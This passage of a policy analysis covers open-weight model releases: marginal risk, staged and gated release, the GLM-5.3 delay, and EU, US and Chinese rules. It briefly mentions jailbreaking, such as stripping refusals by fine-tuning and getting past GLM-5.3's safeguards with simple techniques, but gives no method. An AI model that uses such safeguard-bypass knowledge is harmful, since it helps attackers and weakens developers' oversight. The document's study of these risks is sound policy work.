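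Williams and colleagues doubt that total risk would stay the same in such cases, because that would require criminals to know about the less protected model already, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths. Those differences also weaken OpenAI's argument about gpt-oss, since a model no better than its rivals overall could still help with a step that they do badly.

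When the baseline includes closed models, the risk that a new open model adds depends on how well their safeguards work. Suppose models are scored from 0 to 100 on how much they help an attacker, and a closed model scores 90 without its safeguards while a new open model scores 80. If the safeguards never work, the open model adds nothing. If they cut the closed model's help to 20, the open model adds 60, assuming no other open model scores above 20.

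For biology, OpenAI's researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what someone could get by tricking the model or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. This is a sensible way to measure raw ability, but using it as the baseline makes the release look safer than it is if o3's safeguards stop even some attackers. The choice hardly mattered for hacking, because the ordinary o3 refused only 0.7 per cent of the tasks.

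Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people get round their safeguards too. A fairer test would give an attacker the same time and money to spend on the open model and on the closed model as sold, and would count banned accounts as well as refusals.

### Who gains from a release

A single figure for marginal risk can also hide which attackers a model helps. Threat-actor profiling means describing the attackers before testing the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to settle these in advance, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer could see the results and then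 decide that the only attackers of concern were those the model did not help.

With profiles, the developer can work out the added risk for each group and then add the groups together:

marginal risk = Σ nᵢ × (qᵢ − pᵢ) × hᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of attempts by group i, pᵢ the chance that an attempt succeeds without the release, qᵢ the chance with it, and hᵢ the harm from a success. (This assumes that the release does not tempt more people to try, which it might.)

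Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices attempt an attack and the release raises each one's chance of success from 1 to 2 in 100,000. That adds 0.01 expected successes. If 20 trained specialists also try, and the release raises each one's chance from 1 to 3 per cent, that adds 0.4, forty times as much. A study that recruited only novices would miss nearly all of the added risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) avoids this by building separate scenarios for different levels of attacker, from phishing by the least capable to ransomware attacks on small companies by more capable ones.

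In the gpt-oss study, the person altering the model had skilled engineers and millions of dollars, while OpenAI defined "High" in biology by how much a model helps novices. A novice would have the altered model only if a skilled team shared its copy, which Tse and colleagues warn could happen. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, all of whom get an open-weight model at once.

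The team that alters the model might not intend any harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publishes the new weights. OpenAI's threat model did not cover this case, so its tests could not show how much such a model would help a novice who downloaded it.

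## Staged, restricted and delayed release

A developer worried about a model's marginal risk has options between publishing the weights immediately and keeping them private permanently. It can publish a weaker version first, let selected people use the model on the developer's servers, give the weights only to approved researchers, or wait before publishing. Each option protects against different kinds of misuse. Open weights are valuable because people are free to study, change and share the model, and each option takes away some of that freedom.

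### GPT-2 in four steps

The best-known staged release began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November.

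Between the stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI watched for misuse and worked with outside researchers. A team at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so the last stage seemed to add little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. When OpenAI published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

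In August 2019 two young computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. For the last ten weeks of OpenAI's delay, anyone could therefore download something close to the model it was withholding. No flood of GPT-2 propaganda followed either release, which suggests that the danger was small to begin with. The delay did at least give researchers time to study the smaller versions.

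Staging by size lets people study, change and share every version already out, but a smaller version can be a poor guide to the next one. Size also isn't the only thing that matters now, since GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score at building attacks with no more parameters.

### Using a model without holding the file

With structured access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and checks who the users are and what they want to do. It can give different users different functions and read the logs, closing accounts if it finds abuse and admitting more people if it doesn't.

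OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this permanent arrangement with Z.ai's temporary one for GLM-5.3.

Registered users usually lose most of the freedoms that open weights give. They can study the model's answers but not its internal activity, and if they fine-tune it, the developer keeps the result. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, lets scientists run code on its machines to read and alter the internal activity of large open models. A developer could offer the same for private weights, provided it checked that users' code wasn't copying them. Arditi and colleagues could probably have found their refusal pattern that way. But users still couldn't pass the model on, and they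 would depend on the developer to keep the service running and to give its critics access.

Structured access can fail if someone steals an approved account, or if a customer uses the model's answers to train another model. It can also keep out people with a good reason to use the model, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to analyse an attack on its systems.

### Giving the file to approved people

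In a gated download, approved people receive the weights themselves. Meta used this procedure for LLaMA, its first Llama model, announced on 24 February 2023. Meta reviewed researchers' applications case by case, and the licence allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

A gate like this gets weaker as it admits more people. If each of n recipients has the same small chance p of leaking the file, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

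1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each recipient independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights. With 100 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent, and with 1,000 it is 63 per cent. The developer can make leaks less likely by vetting recipients more strictly, or by hiding a different mark in each copy so that it can trace a leak, but a single leak would still make the model available to everyone.

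Approved researchers can study and change the model as freely as an open one, but they can't share it, so outsiders can't easily check or build on their work. The makers of Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA, partly solved this in 2023 by publishing only the differences between their weights and Meta's. People needed a copy of LLaMA to rebuild Vicuna, but because of the leak, anyone could get one by then. Zou and colleagues later used Vicuna to discover the attack strings that also worked on ChatGPT, so safety research benefited from a model that the leak had helped to spread.

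In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) recommend gated downloads for some frontier models. They point to dbGaP and UK Biobank, two collections of genetic and health data that only approved researchers may use. The comparison is helpful but a little optimistic, because far more people want free copies of frontier models than want this kind of data. UK Biobank moved away from downloads in 2024, and most researchers now analyse its data on its own platform. That is closer to what Özcan and colleagues call a sandbox, where researchers experiment with a model without getting the weights. They suggest sandboxes for wider, lower-risk use, and admit that running either system takes money and staff.

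### Publishing later

A developer can also sell access to a model now and publish the weights later. A precedent in software is the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced in 2016. It lets people read, change and share the code from the first day, but they need permission for most commercial use. After at most four years, each version automatically comes under an open-source licence. HashiCorp adopted the licence in 2023 for Terraform, a tool for managing cloud computers, and unhappy users responded by continuing the last open version under the name OpenTofu.

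Under the Business Source License, a developer publishes code immediately but delays full permission to use it. That works against a competitor, who can be sued, but it would not stop an attacker. A developer that delays for safety has to hold back the weights themselves, so nobody else can study, change or share them in the meantime. The software licence is more binding, however, because MariaDB cannot withdraw the future permission it promised for a version it has already released, whereas a company that promises to publish weights next year can decide not to.

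Developers also often delay releasing weights for reasons unrelated to safety. Moonshot took about as long to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, so the length of Z.ai's delay is not in itself evidence of caution. Judging its caution requires knowing what the company did during the delay.

### GLM-5.3, August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August and said that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not intended such a large improvement in exploiting flaws.

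Z.ai planned to share the model first with selected partners, then with more people, and to publish the weights about two weeks later, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. It would keep the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights. (OpenAI had done so in July 2025, before it published gpt-oss.)

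ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names the testers, who included researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. It is unclear how much earlier than ordinary customers they got the model. By 18 August, noze was describing GLM-5.3 as a model that people used through Z.ai's interface. If the testers got it only on the day of the announcement, they had it to themselves for at most four days. They had probably started earlier, because the public register of flaws that Z.ai opened that day already contained their work.

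The register listed 2,436 flaws, 1,097 of them rated high or critical. Axios attributes them to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so GLM-5.3 may not have found them all. One company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 1,364, and the Tsinghua laboratory 325. As noze points out, these results came from a programme involving many organisations and don't show what the model could do alone. Z.ai had made only 53 flaws public by 18 August and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, as is usual while the software's maintainers prepare fixes. It also started Open Source Shield, a scheme that offers to check selected open-source projects for flaws.

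Sources disagree about when Z.ai published the weights. noze gives 25 August, three days early, while KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), from a German technology site, gives 28 August. The later date is more likely. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was out, and DeepLearning.AI's article on the same news still listed the main model's weights as due. Z.ai may have created the download page on the 25th and opened it to the public on the 28th, which would explain the discrepancy.

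By 2 September, noze counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of the Flash version. Volunteers had already made compressed copies of the main model, and one set of these had 74,544 downloads of its own. If a tester had found a serious problem that week, Z.ai could have done very little about it.

### What two weeks can achieve

Two weeks is long enough for some useful tests. A company with Z.ai's computing power could fine-tune a copy of the model to remove its refusals and measure what it can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Outsiders can also work quickly if they get the model early, as the British and American institutes did when they tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. Without early access, they tend to finish too late. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model, and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about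 three weeks after the weights came out.

Lasting safeguards are harder to add in that time. It was too late to filter the training data, because Z.ai had built GLM-5.3 on an existing base model. The company told reporters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems stayed on Z.ai's servers, and the training did not work very well. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts using simple techniques, without fine-tuning. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published these results, competes with Z.ai, but the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack scenarios.

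Z.ai could not keep its promise to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users after publishing the weights either, unless it removed those abilities from the public version. Z.ai's model card, the description published with the weights, does not mention any removal and lists the same hacking scores as the announcement. According to Axios, the company acknowledged on the day of the announcement that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model.

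A delay can also give defenders time to repair software, but two weeks is very little. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) reported on its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that it had told open-source projects about 5,087 flaws found by its models. As far as it knew, they had fixed 629, or 12 per cent. That share will probably rise because many of the reports were recent, but nearly seven months had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. People are the bottleneck, as outside experts had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws the models had produced. Most of the flaws that Z.ai was keeping secret in mid-August were therefore probably still unfixed at the end of the month, when anyone could download GLM-5.3 and start looking for them.

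The published evidence is also one-sided. The model card explains in detail how Z.ai measured hacking ability, including the time limits and the steps it took to prevent cheating, which helps outsiders check the scores. But it gives no refusal rates, no results from tests of an altered copy and no account of what the partners concluded about misuse. Z.ai also announced the approximate release date before it had finished the assessments, and didn't say what result would have made it wait longer. The delay was still a change from publishing at once, and it gave defenders notice of what was coming. But there is no public evidence that the model was safer on 28 August than on 14 August.

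### Green, yellow and red

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues, a procedure for choosing how to release a model. Developers first consider four factors. The deployment environment is where and under what rules people will use the model. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, from ordinary users to teams with as many resources as the developer. Enabling capability is what the model can do after a well-resourced group has fine-tuned it. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for instance because companies that make DNA to order screen the sequences customers request. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what societal resilience can absorb.

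The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone strips out the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take extra measures | Releases in stages, restricts access to vetted people or particular uses, or offers an interface while it decides about the weights |
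| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line in an area such as biological threats | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

The framework adapts an earlier one, written mainly for models that stay under their developers' control. In the earlier version, the safeguards for yellow-zone models were checking customers' identities and filtering their inputs and the models' outputs. Tse and colleagues accept that neither works once weights are public, so they use yellow to mean that the developer should not simply publish the weights. They also want developers to retest a model whenever they change its training data, the tools it can use or the form of release. If a published model turns out to be red, only hosts, download sites and defenders can still respond.

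This is a clear improvement on asking only whether to publish, but it leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. The four considerations have no scales or numbers, and Tse and colleagues recommend weighing them together instead of testing each one, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is particularly hard to judge, because developers have to compare the risk with what "the receiving society" can absorb, and published weights reach every society at once. A model that is tolerable for a country with well-defended hospitals may be too dangerous for a neighbour without them.

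It is also unclear how a yellow model becomes green. Staged access can reveal problems, but it doesn't change the weights. If GLM-5.3 was too risky to publish on 14 August, Z.ai should be able to name a test result, a repair or a new defence that made it acceptable two weeks later.

Tse and colleagues use the GLM-5.3 release as their example of choosing a suitable channel. They write that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but their source, Z.ai's own post of 14 August, could describe only the company's plans. Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.ai. The framework treats testing a maliciously fine-tuned copy as a necessary step before an open release, but Z.ai's model card reports no such tests. Z.ai may have run them privately, and the framework came out after the release, so it would be unfair to accuse the company of breaking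 its own rules. Still, the release illustrates the order of the steps better than the evidence needed to move from one to the next.

*Beyond the Binary*, written by Özcan and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also proposes that openness depend on risk. Most models would stay open, and those already published would not need to be withdrawn. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

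The two proposals differ mainly in who sets the thresholds and what a developer has to prove. Tse and colleagues let the developer weigh added risk against added benefit, and expect different developers to reach different conclusions. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting thresholds and test methods, with help from experts in fields such as biology. A developer would release a model openly only if it had credible evidence that it could manage the risks. It could present that evidence in a safety case, which sets out precise claims about a system, the evidence for them and the argument connecting the two. Under an outside standard like this, Z.ai would have had to do more than complete an assessment. But Özcan and colleagues' proposal doesn't set the thresholds either, and its tier of restricted downloads could fail in the same way as LLaMA's.

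### Waiting twelve months when rivals wait four to seven

Suppose a developer launches a closed model in January that is the best in the world at hacking, and promises to publish the weights the following January. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the closed frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months. If that holds, a rival will publish the weights of an equally capable model between May and August. For the first 4 to 7 months, the delay keeps this level of ability away from people who need their own copy of the weights. An attacker can use the rival's model for the remaining 5 to 8 months.

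xAI launched Grok 2 in August 2024 and published the weights a year later. By then DeepSeek had released R1, a stronger model, under the MIT licence, so withholding Grok 2's weights for the last few months can have prevented very little misuse.

The first 4 to 7 months could still be valuable if the developer uses them to help defenders, for example by letting them search important software for flaws with the closed model, as Anthropic did. On Anthropic's figures, though, most of the reported flaws might still need repairs when the rival publishes. The period may also be a little longer than the lag suggests, because rivals cannot build on withheld weights.

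The last 5 to 8 months of the delay do protect against some misuse, because the rival's model may match the developer's at hacking but be much worse at biology. But researchers have to wait a year to study the model's internals, and speakers of small languages have to wait a year to adapt it. Once the developer publishes the weights, everyone gets the same freedoms they would have had at the start, but the model is no longer near the frontier.

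The developer could avoid much of that loss by publishing once another open-weight model had matched its own in every dangerous subject, instead of on a fixed date. In this example, that might be as early as May. This approach would need careful testing, and the least cautious developer would determine the timing. If every company that could publish such a model agreed to wait twelve months, the delay would provide a full year of protection, but a single company that refused could cut that to four months.

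## Legal duties before weights are released

An agreement to delay releases fails as soon as one capable developer refuses to join. A law can bind that developer too, at least if the developer wants to do business where the law applies. The European Union has had binding rules since August 2025 and California since January 2026. In autumn 2026 Congress was still debating national rules for the United States, and China had proposed export controls on AI technology. Many of these rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and several of the best open-weight models may fall below that threshold.

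### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the provider is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the copyright and training-summary duties.

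To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission interpreted this strictly in its non-binding guidelines of July 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A licence fails if it limits commercial use or makes large users get separate permission. GLM-5.2 should qualify because Z.ai released it under the MIT licence. Kimi K3 should not, because hosting companies with more than $20 million in revenue need an agreement with Moonshot. Without the exemption, Moonshot has more paperwork but can still publish the weights.

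A model that poses "systemic risk" loses the exemption whatever its licence. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models, according to the copy of the guidelines hosted by PPC Land (2025). The provider must notify the Commission but does not need its approval to publish the model. The provider must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

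Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token of text. Kimi K3 uses about 103 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the threshold after some 16 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.03 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵

Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably over the threshold. GLM-5.3 may be under it. Z.ai trained GLM-5, an earlier model of almost the same size, on 28.5 trillion tokens with about 40 billion parameters in use, or about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If GLM-5.3 had similar initial training, it crossed the threshold only if its later training, which also counts, was very large. GLM-5.3, which CAISI judged the most capable open-weight model at hacking, may therefore need documents in the EU but no safety tests, unless the Commission designates it.

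An open-weight developer can meet most of the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code recognises that open models are hard to monitor after release, and puts more weight on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users. The duty to guard the weights against theft ends once the developer has published them. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act.

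The duty to reduce risk is harder to meet. Suppose a developer removes the refusals from a copy of its model and finds that the copy could help someone make a biological weapon. Filters on the developer's servers would not reduce that risk once the weights were public, so the developer would have to retrain the model or keep it closed. The Act can therefore in effect forbid a release without mentioning open weights.

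The rules for people who alter a model are weaker. Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May explain that the Commission uses a threshold as a guide: whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. This protects a hospital or university that fine-tunes a model, but it also leaves out someone who removes a model's refusals, because doing so takes very little computation.

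Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, a recall would do little more than remove the download page, so the Commission's best chance to act is before publication. The notification duty helps because it can apply while the developer is still training the model.

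### From SB 1047 to the state laws of 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, reported to the president on open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, assess it regularly and act if necessary. That finding is dated because no open model at the time could attack a company network on its own. The advice has held up better, and CAISI's tests of Chinese models are roughly what it called for. But the government has never said what test result would lead it to act.

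In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut their models down completely.

The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models. Critics said this would end open releases at the frontier, because nobody can shut down a model on a stranger's computer. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had it amended so that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Modified copies were harder to settle. Under the final bill, the original developer's duties would still have covered a fine-tuned copy unless someone had spent at least $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations on altering it. Developers would therefore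 have had to take reasonable care over cheap modifications that strangers might make. Supporters could reply that cheap changes are the easiest to foresee and test for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it targeted the largest models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no shutdown duty and leaves the release decision to the developer. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish a report before or when they release a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law applies equally to open and closed models. Open-weight developers can comply because the law requires them to disclose information but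 does not require them to control copies of their models.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach after the governor negotiated changes to a stricter bill. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and its main addition, according to the privacy association IAPP, is a requirement for independent audits. These laws could help outsiders see how a company decided to publish weights, but they would not prevent it from publishing a model it had honestly described as dangerous.

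### The White House's exemption for open models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for classified benchmarks and a voluntary review of advanced models, according to Coleman (2026). The White House showed companies the resulting framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either. The government gets 30 days to review a model before release. Open models are exempt, and the framework explicitly states that it does not restrict them after release.

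Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) confirms the exemption. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials were considering whether to end it. CAISI does test open models outside the framework, but its results for GLM-5.3 came too late to affect the release.

This exemption is backwards if the review is meant to find dangerous abilities before release, because open releases are the ones that companies cannot correct afterwards. It makes more sense as industrial policy. The US government wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and Chinese developers would be unlikely to join a voluntary American review. But a developer that plans to publish a frontier model's weights at launch could avoid the review that a more cautious competitor has accepted.

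### Bills before Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan and four others. By early September the House had referred it to two committees and taken no further action, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with no exemption for open weights.

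All developers of such models would publish a report before or when they released a model. Larger companies would also need a public safety framework and an annual audit. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have the heaviest duties. They would have to hire a government-licensed assessor to judge at least every six months whether their precautions were good enough. Publishing the weights of a model already on sale could count as a "substantial modification" and require a new report. This provision would fit cases like Muse Spark, which Meta sold as a closed model before releasing the weights of a later version.

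These duties do not amount to a licence for each model, but the commerce secretary could suspend a release that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first with a provisional order of up to 45 days and then with renewable 90-day orders. An order would normally extend to fine-tuned, compressed and merged copies of the model. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It could stop a release before publication or make the developer take down its files afterwards, but it probably would not bind a stranger who already had a copy.

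The FRONTIER Act also addresses marginal risk, but not clearly. A developer could disregard information that people can already find in "a source other than a foundation model", but could not excuse its model's answers by showing that another open model gives the same ones. This would prevent risk from rising gradually as each release is compared with the last. Yet the bill counts help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from an open model anyone can download is publicly available. Congress would need to settle whether developers may use other open models as a baseline.

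The computing threshold is a larger problem. By the same estimate, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the bill probably would not cover it or GLM-5.3. The emergency power has the same threshold, so it would probably not cover them either. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods keep making smaller models more capable.

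The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) avoids the dispute over SB 1047. Its shutdown duty would fall on companies that offer a model through an interface or hosting service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A large cloud company that hosted a model would have this duty, but a developer that only published the weights would not. Companies could comply because they would have to shut down only the copies they run. Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the bill, argues that the government had to improvise in June when it used an export-control order against Anthropic's models. The bill would give the government a better tool for hosted models but no power over private copies.

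Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, and would override state AI laws. They had not published a text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would apply to the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have such models.

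The definition of "most advanced" could decide whether the Senate bill ever affects open weights. If it meant the best models available at the time, an open model that trailed by six months would never qualify, even if it could do everything that had made last year's closed models dangerous. If Congress instead named a fixed ability, such as building working attacks on a browser without human help, the law would cover open models once they reached it. A fixed ability is harder to define and test than an amount of computation, but it is much more directly related to the danger.

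### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has more influence than the US government over the next open-weight releases, because most of the capable developers are Chinese. Its 2023 rules on generative AI deal mainly with services for the public. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, observes that China's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. Publishing weights abroad differs from running a chatbot in China, and the 2023 rules do not clearly require a company to test a model's hacking or biological abilities first.

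The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards body TC260 published in September 2025, deals more directly with open models. It warns that flaws in an open model can spread to the systems people build on it and that criminals can adapt such models. But the framework is guidance, and it sets no penalties for companies that ignore it.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable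 and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption clearly helps people who share GLM-5.3 today, but it may not cover a new model on the day of its release, since those weights are not yet public. If the new model used a listed technology, Z.ai might need the simplified licence. A developer could easily comply with that requirement, and officials would gain a chance to stop a release before the weights became public. They might do so to prevent misuse or to keep a commercially valuable model in China. The draft's exemption and simpler licensing suggest that Beijing wants to keep open releases going while gaining some control over them.

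### Liability for altered copies

A developer may also have to pay for harm caused by a model it has released. In most American states, a victim would have to show that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm. With open weights, the developer could blame the person who removed the safeguards and the criminal who used the altered copy. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible for a crime it should have foreseen, and a developer can easily foresee that someone will remove the safeguards. But there is no settled rule on how much testing is enough before a company publishes weights.

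The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a victim must show that the software was defective but not that its maker was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a fine-tuned model should therefore be exempt, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells is not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company like Z.ai, which gives weights away but sells access to the same model. The directive would also do little for most victims of fraud, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data but not purely financial losses.

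Liability can encourage developers to test carefully before release without requiring a regulator's approval. It works poorly for disasters, because the damages could far exceed the developer's assets, and for anonymous misuse, because the victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

### The same tests for open and closed models

Some companies that sell closed models support mandatory testing. OpenAI asked Congress in September for testing, independent assessment and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*), and Anthropic also favours mandatory tests. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audits in the FRONTIER Act. Both companies could gain if the rules slowed their open competitors. Their argument still needs an answer,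 because a model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous whether its developer sells access or gives the weights away, and mistakes are harder to correct after an open release.

The main objection, made in an AI Frontiers essay, is that a company that controls its model can more easily meet licensing, export and liability rules than one whose model is on thousands of private machines. An open developer that crosses a legal threshold may suddenly face unlimited liability for other people's misuse without knowing what "reasonable care" requires. Cautious companies will probably stop publishing models that reach the threshold. The essay argues that governments should permit open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of risk.

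This objection is strong against open-ended liability and duties to monitor every copy, but weak against testing. A training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, if an NVIDIA H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed. A company that can afford that can usually afford a serious evaluation. The essay accepts that governments could, if necessary, require developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI, and explain their decision in writing. It also argued in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but this is no longer true for hacking.

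The two sides therefore agree more about testing than about what should follow a bad result. They also need to agree on what "the same tests" means. A fair rule would test each model in the form the public will get it. The developer of an open model would have to fine-tune a copy as an attacker would, and the seller of a closed model would have to let testers try to get past its filters.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving American companies an exemption from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after it had passed an independent risk evaluation. The exemption would give companies a reason to accept testing, but the plan depends on evaluators who can fail a model when its release date is near.

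### Whether publishing weights is speech

American opponents of restrictions also have a free-speech argument. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The government classed such software as a munition and told him he needed an export licence. He argued in *Bernstein v. United States* that source code is speech, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, meaning an official ban on speech before it happens. American courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech. A panel of federal appeals judges agreed with him in 1999. The full court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again.

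*Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, which strengthens the general argument. The argument is weaker when applied to weights. The judges in *Bernstein* stressed that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, and they did not extend their ruling to all software. People do not read the 753 billion numbers in Z.ai's model to learn the company's ideas. However, researchers do exchange weights and learn from them, so a court might still treat publishing them as partly expressive.

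Even then, the government could regulate what the weights do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban addressed what the program did. The government could make a similar argument for a rule about a model's ability to build cyberattacks, but not for a rule against models that express certain political views.

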